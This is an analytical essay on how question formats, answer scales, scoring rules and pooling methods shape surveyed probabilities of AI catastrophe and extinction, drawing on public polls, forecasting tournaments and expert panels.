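A longer list doesn't necessarily produce better estimates. In the car experiment, the figures for what "other" should have been came from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Those people may have given the ignition system too much weight because it was on the page. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made the problem it described seem more important. An organiser who worries about a particular AI risk could therefore raise the estimate for that risk by splitting it across more rows.

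Adding detail to a scenario can also mislead people. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. "An AI-designed virus causes a pandemic" must be at least as probable as "an AI-designed virus escapes from a university laboratory and causes a pandemic", because the second adds a condition. People often judge the more detailed version to be more likely because it sounds more like the sort of thing that happens. In the preprint, Tversky and Kahneman report this error among experts as well as lay people, in settings that include political forecasting.

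Adding detail to a scenario is easy to confuse with unpacking a category, because both make a description longer. Unpacking lists alternatives joined by "or", which shouldn't change the probability of the whole category. Adding detail joins conditions with "and", which should lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Yet either can raise people's estimates. A survey that replaces a vague "AI catastrophe" with one vivid story may therefore leave out other routes to catastrophe and lead people to overestimate the one it describes.

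People also overestimate some rare dangers even when a questionnaire's design doesn't lead them to. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which participants learned how many Americans die in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They generally overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They put annual deaths from botulism at 183, when the actual figure was 2, and deaths from stroke at about 7,000, when it was about 209,000. Their errors resembled the coverage in two newspapers, which reported homicides far more often than fatal diseases. The researchers cautioned that newspapers might follow public opinion as well as shape it.

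Slovic and colleagues infer that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, where scientists who publicly raised remote dangers soon regretted it. But they also cite a study of flood plain residents, who seemed to treat the worst flood they remembered as the limit of what they needed to prepare for. AI catastrophes are familiar from films, and none has ever happened, so availability, or how easily examples come to mind, could push people's estimates in either direction.

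### Three causes of extinction

Polls on human extinction show how much the format of a question can change AI's apparent importance. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

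Elsey and Moss compared these written answers with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three threats from a list, in which 17% chose AI. The format alone should have lowered that figure, because most people seem to have chosen only two threats. Climate change did fall, to 38%, but AI's share was higher than in the written answers. Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. The polls also took place a year apart, so some of the difference could have nothing to do with the list.

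Neither format measures how probable people think AI extinction is. Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elsey and Moss work, asked for that probability directly in an earlier US survey, which they cite. The median answer was about 15% by 2100, although the most common answer was only about 1%. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three causes of extinction without giving them a list, about 7% named AI.

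Those figures come from different groups of people, but a poll of 2,444 US adults that Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023 put both kinds of question to the same respondents. Only 4% picked AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction, far behind nuclear war at 42%. Yet 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. So at least 18% took AI extinction seriously but chose something else as the most likely cause. Those answers are consistent, since someone can think AI is quite dangerous and nuclear war is more so. A newspaper that reported only the 4% would be accurate, but its readers wouldn't learn that 22% considered AI extinction at least moderately likely.

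Risks also seem to compete for places. In that poll, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to choose climate change, and about twice as likely to choose AI (6% against 3%). In the British poll, voters for the right-wing party Reform tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto hadn't mentioned it. They cautiously suggest that Reform voters were less likely to use one of their three places on climate change, and so had room for a less obvious risk. If that is right, a person's answer about AI depends partly on their opinion of climate change.

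These polls measure public opinion in 2023 and 2024, which may have changed a good deal since, and they provide little evidence about the actual danger. Rethink Priorities worried that questions on such an unfamiliar topic might collect "pseudo-opinions". But limiting people to one or three answers has the same effect whether or not those answers are well informed, and it would also affect a panel of experts.

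### AI at number 30 and number 5

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks by severity. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the biggest climb of any risk. Someone who reads only the two-year top ten won't find it.

The ranking comes from a survey of leaders and experts in business, government, academia and civil society, who answered in August and September 2025. The World Economic Forum says 1,105 people scored the severity of at least one risk from 1 to 7, with separate scores for the two horizons. The Forum took a simple average for each risk and sorted the results. The survey asked about each risk's "likely impact" over the period, with no separate question about likelihood, so someone who thinks an AI disaster is improbable within two years but would be devastating could reasonably answer 2 or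 7.

Averaging scores favours risks that everyone considers fairly serious over those that a minority considers extreme. If a fifth of respondents give a risk the maximum score of 7 and the rest give it 3, it averages 3.8 and ranks below a risk that everybody scores at 4. The top score also covers disasters of very different sizes, as it does on the British impact scale.

For 2026 itself, the Forum instead asked respondents to pick the single risk most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale. AI came 8th, chosen by 4% of 1,302 respondents, or about 50 people, whereas it ranks 30th for two years and 5th for ten. This odd sequence probably owes more to the change of question than to anything respondents expect to happen in 2027. When the Forum counts first choices, a few dozen people can lift AI into the top ten, but they barely change an average of more than a thousand scores.

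The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years because respondents may see its dangers as still distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranks second over two years and "cyber insecurity" sixth, and AI could contribute to both. The Forum's unemployment category also includes people who lose their jobs to automation. Some of what respondents fear from AI may therefore count towards other entries, much as splitting a risk spreads its probability over several rows. Environmental harm has six categories, and five of them are in the ten-year top ten. The same respondents could have produced a quite different list if the categories had been different.

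Adverse AI outcomes ranked fifth over ten years, but the average score can't show whether respondents had a catastrophe in mind. The Forum's definition covers negative consequences for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies", which includes everything from an unfair hiring tool to human extinction.

The Forum publishes the lower ranks as well as the top tens. It also let respondents nominate risks missing from the 33, and its report has a section on AI's possible effects over the next decade. The two-year ranking therefore hides AI mainly from people who see only the top ten. But the report's map of how one risk might trigger another leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. If 20% of them had expected AI to set off an armed conflict, the map would show no connection between the two.

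## Do answer scales hide small probabilities or inflate them?

Answer scales do both, sometimes with the same respondents. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Williams, who co-wrote a post about the project with the institute, says the graduates were mostly from the UK and US. When the survey asked for percentages, their median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a follow-up that asked people from the same sample the questions in another form.

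The follow-up first showed respondents ten examples of events and their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio |
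|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 implies 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance implies about 530. The two answers would also fall on opposite sides of the British government's old likelihood cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year. A 5% chance by 2100 is roughly 1 in 1,500 a year, well above the cutoff. A 1 in 15 million chance is below it even as a total for the whole period.

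The institute's second version used odds and also showed people several very rare events, and either change could have lowered the answers. The median for extinction ended up close to the odds given for a newborn becoming president, which suggests that the examples influenced the answers. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed experiments to separate the two effects: show the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), or ask for odds after fairly common examples, such as rolling a five on a die. The order of the surveys could also matter, since respondents to the follow-up may have already thought about extinction once.

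*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less worrying than "1 in 20". This could help explain the survey result, though it seems to point the other way. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may find "1 in 1,000" alarming and keep adding zeros until the odds sound remote enough. The effect would have to be enormous to explain a 600,000-fold gap alone, so the examples probably contributed. The review recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against making people compare "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which respondents in the follow-up had to do to use the examples.

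Nobody had run the test on experts, so it isn't clear how far this applies to them. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one in the tournament, where the median forecast of AI extinction was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions). Another commenter replied that a six-digit ratio could shrink a great deal and still be large. Even if experts were a thousand times less sensitive to the format than the graduates, their answers could still shift several hundredfold.

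So neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million reliably shows what the graduates believed. Many of them probably had no number in mind until they had to give one on the form.

### A hundred points in five boxes

Saeri and colleagues used a different format for their 272 experts. For each AI risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data online, gives the question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from that risk between 2025 and 2030. The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

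The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The table shows the mean chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
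| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks. The number with a mean of 10% or more fell from 18 to five (three of the risks in the table, plus environmental harm and inequality), but every mean stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

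These figures are far larger than the tiny probabilities that a coarse scale might hide, partly because the "catastrophic" category is broad. The definitions cover ten kinds of harm, and the instructions told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the category includes a global breakdown of truth and trust and a global loss of privacy. The financial entry reads "economic collapse to global economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion and raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. A harm costing $20 billion a year would still reach the new threshold by 2030 if an expert added up the five years of losses.

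Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. Their panel members were specialists in AI risk with no established forecasting record, and some had nominated themselves. Volunteers may worry about AI more than their colleagues do, and most about the risks they study. The panel disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic box.

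MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, gives a firmer impression. Its first takeaway is that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Like the paper, it adds that established risk frameworks would call such a probability "intolerable". The frameworks the paper cites are American guidelines for dams, and engineers can at least inspect a dam when they estimate its probability of failure.

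The format also affected which risks looked important. Every expert also separately chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in those choices but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things the severity scale missed.

### The pull towards equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that even people who know something about a subject give probabilities that are too close to an equal split across the options the analyst offers, an effect called partition dependence. If they divide 100 points among five boxes, for example, the bias pulls each box towards 20. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who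 knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Availability and ambiguity, which earlier researchers had used to explain the car experiment, couldn't fully account for it.

Changing a few words in a question can change the probability people report. If you ask people whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and their answers move towards 1/2. If you ask how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, and their answers move towards 1/7. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of such experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. They mostly confirmed the effect, but it was weaker than in the original. One of the scenarios and a test involving bets gave no consistent support. Suleymanov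 (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, lists earlier studies that found partition dependence, where reported probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided, among doctors, lawyers, options traders and professional forecasters.

How much of the expert panel's 10% could this explain? In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu (2008) propose a simple model in which a reported probability $r$ is a mixture of the person's belief $b$ and an equal share of the $n$ boxes:

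$$r = (1-w)\,b + \frac{w}{n}$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0, for someone who reports exactly what they believe, to 1, for someone who splits the points equally. With five boxes the last term is $0.2w$, so an expert who considered a catastrophe impossible would report 10% if $w$ were 0.5 and 5% if $w$ were 0.25. In principle, a panel made up entirely of such experts could have produced both of the study's headline figures.

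The published results make that unlikely, because the experts evidently put more points towards the severe end than even spreading would produce. Even spreading can't raise a small probability above 20%, and the two highest risks had means above 20%, although their intervals extend below it. Even spreading would also give every risk an average severity of 3 out of 5, but the five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49.

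The low answers are more useful, because they limit how large $w$ could have been. In this model, nobody can report less than $0.2w$. The mean for competitive dynamics under mitigations was 7%, so the average weight on that question was at most 0.35. If the same weight applied throughout, we can solve for the belief behind each reported figure:

$$b = \frac{r - 0.2w}{1-w}$$

| Reported mean | Belief if $w = 0.2$ | Belief if $w = 0.35$ |
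|---|---|---|
| 7% (competitive dynamics, with mitigations) | 3.8% | 0% |
| 10% (the reference level) | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| 12.8% (false information) | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| 18.0% (power centralization) | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 21.9% | 22.3% |

On these assumptions, partition dependence could have roughly doubled the figures near 10%, but it hardly affected the highest ones. The count of 18 risks is therefore much less reliable than the finding that experts are seriously worried about dangerous capabilities and weapons. The figures near 5% are the least reliable, since partition dependence could account for most or all of each one.

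Experts do seem to have left points in a box by habit for one of the 24 risks, harm to the welfare of AI systems. None of the ten kinds of harm covered it, and experts said they struggled to fit it into the scale. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts but included it in the finding that all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

A different model gives a less reassuring answer. In Suleymanov's, people raise each belief to a power $\lambda$ and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

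$$r_i = \frac{b_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j b_j^{\lambda}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the report matches the expert's belief, and if it is 0, every box gets an equal share. If an expert spreads the remaining points evenly over the four lower levels, a reported 10% corresponds to a belief of 4.7% when $\lambda$ is 0.5, close to the table's lower figure, but to only 1.6% when $\lambda$ is 0.3. Very small beliefs are inflated the most in proportion. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a belief of 0.1% becomes a report of about 1.6%. Suleymanov fitted the model to data on coin flips and found that the strength of the pull toward equal shares varied with the set of boxes, so a value of $\lambda$ estimated elsewhere can't simply be used to correct the AI figures.

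A better test would randomly assign experts to forms with different boxes. For half the panel, the "catastrophic" box could be divided into four, ranging from a million deaths to extinction. Four of the form's eight boxes would then be catastrophic, so an even split across them all would put 50% on catastrophe rather than 20%. If the panel's total for catastrophe rose sharply, the original figures would look much less trustworthy. The longer form would also separate extinction from smaller disasters, which the five-level scale can't do, but it might inflate the total. A yes-or-no question has the same problem, because an even split between two boxes also puts 50% on catastrophe. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) reports that biases of this kind persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires.

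### Eighteen catastrophes at 10% each

If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Using the published means for the top five risks and 10% for the other 13 raises this to 91%. Even with mitigations, 24 independent risks at 5% each would give a 71% chance that at least one occurs.

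Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts about the combined probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, that disaster could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

At one extreme, the catastrophes in the survey would all happen together, except that the most likely risk would sometimes cause one alone. The probability of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. At the other extreme, it could reach 100%. The 18 catastrophes can't all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to at least 180%. The survey doesn't narrow this range, and a government would presumably prepare differently at each end.

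Also asking the panel how likely AI is to cause any catastrophe at this level by 2030 would have narrowed the range. If the panel had answered 85%, its separate answers would have been consistent with independent risks. An answer of 25% would have meant that the experts either expected the same few disasters to fall into most of the categories or gave each category too high a probability. The second possibility is a real concern because, according to support theory, people tend to assign more total probability to parts judged separately than to the whole.

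Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the expert panel's 10%. But those tournaments used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths where the panel's scale had one million. On a Pareto curve with exponent $a$, raising the threshold 800-fold divides the probability by $800^a$. A 10% chance of a million deaths then becomes a 0.35% chance of 800 million if $a$ is 0.5, and about a 0.01% chance if $a$ is 1, so a heavy tail could reconcile the two sets of forecasts. This check is rough because the panel's definition also includes harms that kill nobody, and even forecasts that agree can both be wrong.

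### Rounding, words and platform limits

Rounding to whole points can't explain means of 10%, since even a panel that rounded every tiny belief up to 1% would average only 1%. Rounding matters more for outcomes that people consider very rare, and people round even when the form lets them be more precise. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the institute's 2022 tournament, calculates some averages "excluding zeros", which suggests that some participants entered exactly zero for extinction. They probably meant "too small to bother with", since a literal zero would mean that no evidence could ever change their minds.

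Drawing the scale as a line doesn't solve this. On a line ten centimetres long, a probability of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the end. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to have medical experts mark several probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts seemed to space their marks to look pleasing. The researchers then asked them to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics, but the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands and the experts found it hard or impossible to picture that many. They also had trouble with lotteries like Kaplan and Garrick's basket of coupons, because these involved situations too rare or unethical to imagine easily.

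Intelligence agencies often replace numbers with words. The lowest term on the probability yardstick that British analysts use is "remote chance", which covers anything up to about 5%. The lowest term on the American equivalent is "almost no chance", which covers 1% to 5%. An analyst on the British scale would have to describe both of the graduates' answers about AI extinction, 2% and 1 in 30 million, as a remote chance, which hides a 600,000-fold difference. If a reader then takes "remote chance" to mean 2.5%, the middle of the band, the term inflates the first answer slightly and the second 750,000-fold.

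Agencies fixed the meanings of these words because looser language had caused trouble. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how David Gray, an American general, believed that his own imprecise wording had contributed to a serious strategic blunder, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events into bands like those the words stand for, and the forecasts became less accurate. The questions mostly resolved within about a year and had ordinary probabilities, so the study is good evidence that bands lose information in general, but much weaker evidence about what they do to a 1-in-10,000 risk.

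Forecasting websites also restrict which probabilities people can enter. Good Judgment Open takes forecasts in whole percentages, so people can round a small probability down to 0% or up to 1%. Metaculus has limited answers to yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so anyone whose estimate is below 0.1% has to round up. Any answer there to a question about human extinction therefore implies at least eight million expected deaths, even if the forecaster privately agrees with the 1-in-30-million answer. Across a hundred separate questions about absurdly unlikely disasters, the forecasts would add up to at least 0.1 expected disasters, because nobody could enter less.

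Experience on such sites may not help much with rare events. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of resolved questions that their 20% answers should have been 15%, but someone who can only enter whole percentages gets no practice at distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000.

### How scoring affects the choice between zero and one

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that compares each forecast with what happened. The most common is the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the forecast $f$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

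$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the same whatever the forecaster enters. The second is the expected penalty for entering something other than $p$, and for small probabilities it is tiny. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, entering 0% adds an expected penalty of $0.001^2$, or one millionth of a point. Doing this on 1,000 such questions adds an expected penalty of a thousandth of a point, the same as being about three percentage points off on a single question.

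The logarithmic score treats zeros very differently. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. The expected cost of entering $f$ when the truth is $p$ is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

As $f$ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. Someone who enters exactly zero for an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

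| Forecast when the truth is 0.1% | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward honesty if the form accepts any number, because forecasters get their best expected score by entering the probability they believe. This changes when the form takes only whole percentages. Under the Brier score, entering 1% for a 0.1% risk adds 81 times as much expected penalty as entering 0%, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score should record the catastrophe as impossible. Under the logarithmic score, the same forecaster should never enter 0% and would have to overstate the risk at least tenfold. An organiser using the same form and the same experts could therefore hide or inflate the risk of a rare catastrophe through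 the choice of scoring rule.

Under the logarithmic score, one careless zero can ruin a participant's whole record, so a site that uses it has good reason to forbid zeros, which brings back the floor. The score also rewards small probabilities properly only if enough questions resolve, and for rare events that takes a very long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If all 38 had concerned independent events with a 0.1% chance, there would have been a 96% chance that none of them happened. In that case, anyone who had entered 0% every time would have had a perfect score under either rule.

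## What do medians, consensus rounds and fitted ranges do to the tail?

Even if every expert answers honestly, on a scale fine enough to express their beliefs, someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Six say 0.1%, three say 5% and one says 50%. Four common rules for combining these estimates give results that differ by up to a factor of 66.

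| Rule | Combined chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.65% | 6.5 million |
| 10% trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest answers, average the rest) | 1.9% | 19 million |
| Mean | 6.6% | 66 million |

A register with a 1% cutoff would omit this catastrophe if the analysts used the median or the geometric mean of odds, but would include it if they used either of the other two methods.

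### What each rule assumes

Suppose you think one of the ten experts is right but have no idea which. You then have a 60% chance of facing a 0.1% risk, a 30% chance of facing a 5% risk and a 10% chance of facing a 50% risk. The overall chance of the catastrophe is the mean:

$$0.6 \times 0.1\% + 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 6.56\%$$

The mean also preserves expected harm, because the expected death toll it gives is the average of the ten experts' own. But one person can dominate it. The expert at 50% supplies 5 of the 6.56 percentage points, and if that expert meant to type 5%, the correct mean would be 2.1%.

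The median protects against such mistakes, so it makes sense when the organisers have good reason to treat extreme answers as noise, as in a large public poll where some people click at random. But it also limits the influence of sincere extreme answers. If all four of the more worried experts raised their estimates to 100%, the median would still be 0.1%.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who think about small probabilities in terms of factors, so that the step from 1% to 0.1% matters as much as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The analyst multiplies the $n$ experts' odds together, takes the $n$th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

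$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Very low answers have a lot of influence under this rule. If one of the six experts at 0.1% had said one in a million instead, the result would have halved to 0.33%, while the mean would have fallen only from 6.56% to 6.55%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of a large survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski (2024) accepts the rule's theoretical appeal but advises using it only if extreme predictions can be taken at face value, since they might just be overconfident.

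A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Analysts can avoid this by raising every answer below some limit to that limit, which amounts to adding a response floor after the experts have answered. With a floor of 1%, the ten experts' combined figure rises from 0.65% to 2.6%. Adamczewski considered this kind of adjustment too subjective for a headline result, because the choice of floor greatly affects the combined figure.

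Trimming equal numbers of low and high answers has unequal effects on a lopsided panel. Dropping one of the six answers of 0.1% changes almost nothing, while dropping the 50% answer removes about three-quarters of the total. Trimming is easiest to defend when careless answers are likely at both ends and the organisers chose the rule before they saw the data.

### Which rule forecasts best?

A mathematical argument against the median is that, under the logarithmic score, it can do worse than the panel's members do on average, whereas the mean of their probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds cannot. If the catastrophe happened, the ten experts would score −5.1 on average, their mean forecast −2.7 and their median −6.9. If nothing happened, which almost everyone considers more likely, the median would score best.

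The experimental evidence comes mostly from ordinary events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared several rules for combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical questions and more than 1,300 forecasters. The best rule averaged the forecasters' log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds, and then moved the result further from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so their average is too close to 50%.

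The adjustment could make tail probabilities far too low, though it may be good advice for elections. One version squares the ten experts' combined odds, which takes 0.65% down to about 0.004%. If the experts all learned of the danger from the same few papers, they don't hold separate evidence, and the adjustment has no justification.

Nobody can settle the matter by waiting for results, because showing that the mean was too high would take about 45 independent questions on which panels split the same way and no catastrophe occurred. Ruling out the 0.65% figure in favour of the median would take about 460 such questions.

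It is also unclear whose answers deserve more weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The worried minority may be better informed, or people who already worry may seek out the research. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts in its 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions, so that record gives no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

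The mean seems the safest default for deciding whether a catastrophe deserves attention at all, because its errors are visible. Anyone who sees a mean of 6.6% can ask who said 50%, but someone who sees a median of 0.1% has no reason to ask whether anyone gave a high estimate.

### What AI surveys report

The best-known figure in this field is a median from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey randomly gave respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

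| What would cause it | People | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of people put the chance at 10% or more. The higher median in the middle row is odd, since that question covers only loss of control, which is one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the answers.

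AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that correcting them wouldn't change the median and would barely change the mean. This is right, but the effect depends on how the answers are combined. With a geometric mean of odds, those corrections could easily decide the result.

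The same survey has a clearer case of a median hiding a minority view. It asked some researchers how likely machines were to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within ten years. According to Adamczewski, the median answer was 0% and the mean was 6%. When the question was about twenty years, the median was 2% and the mean was 12.3%. A government that planned from the medians would have had little reason to prepare for full automation by 2033, although some of the researchers thought it a serious possibility.

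Adamczewski nevertheless used the median for the main chart of the results, with "very low" confidence that this was an improvement on the mean. Adamczewski had "very high" confidence in the recommendation to show the range of opinion, for example by shading the middle half of the answers. That shading would help readers see ordinary disagreement, but it would leave out the expert at 50% in the panel of ten, whose answer is outside the middle half.

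More recent panels also report medians. The table compares the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament with the experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Both define a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
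| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The spread behind such medians can be very wide. In 2022, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The institute's announcement of the 2026 results gives only medians. A panel with a median of 1% could have 49% of its members at 50%, which would put its mean above 24%, or it could have nobody above 2%.

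The experts in 2026 come from a standing panel that had 339 members when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. That paper's headline results are also medians. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030.

The 2026 medians give one strong hint that the tail is heavy. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For about 800 million deaths, 16 million times as many, the chance falls only to between 1% and 5%. On a Pareto curve, that drop corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, a much heavier tail than any in the earlier table. This calculation is crude, since financial damage alone can also qualify as the smaller event and the experts may not have compared their two answers. If it is even approximately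 right, most of the expected harm comes from the largest events, where a median is least informative.

When a panel splits into two camps, the median can also depend on who was invited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If eleven people held each of these views exactly, the median would be about 10%, which nobody believes. Adding one sceptic would lower it to 0.12%, and adding one concerned person instead would raise it to 20%. Either addition would move the mean by less than half a percentage point.

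Close agreement also doesn't prove that a panel knows more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same extinction question that AI authors had been asked. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models' answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Models trained on much the same text could easily share the same mistake. An organiser who replaced a human panel with models would get a confident-looking result and lose most of the dissent at both ends.

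### Bates's low-risk worlds

Pooling rules matter even more when experts estimate a catastrophe in steps. Carlsmith's 2021 model of AI catastrophe multiplies the probabilities of six steps. The first is that AI becomes feasible to build, and the last is that humanity permanently loses power. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) argues that people who use such models overestimate the danger because they ignore uncertainty about each step.

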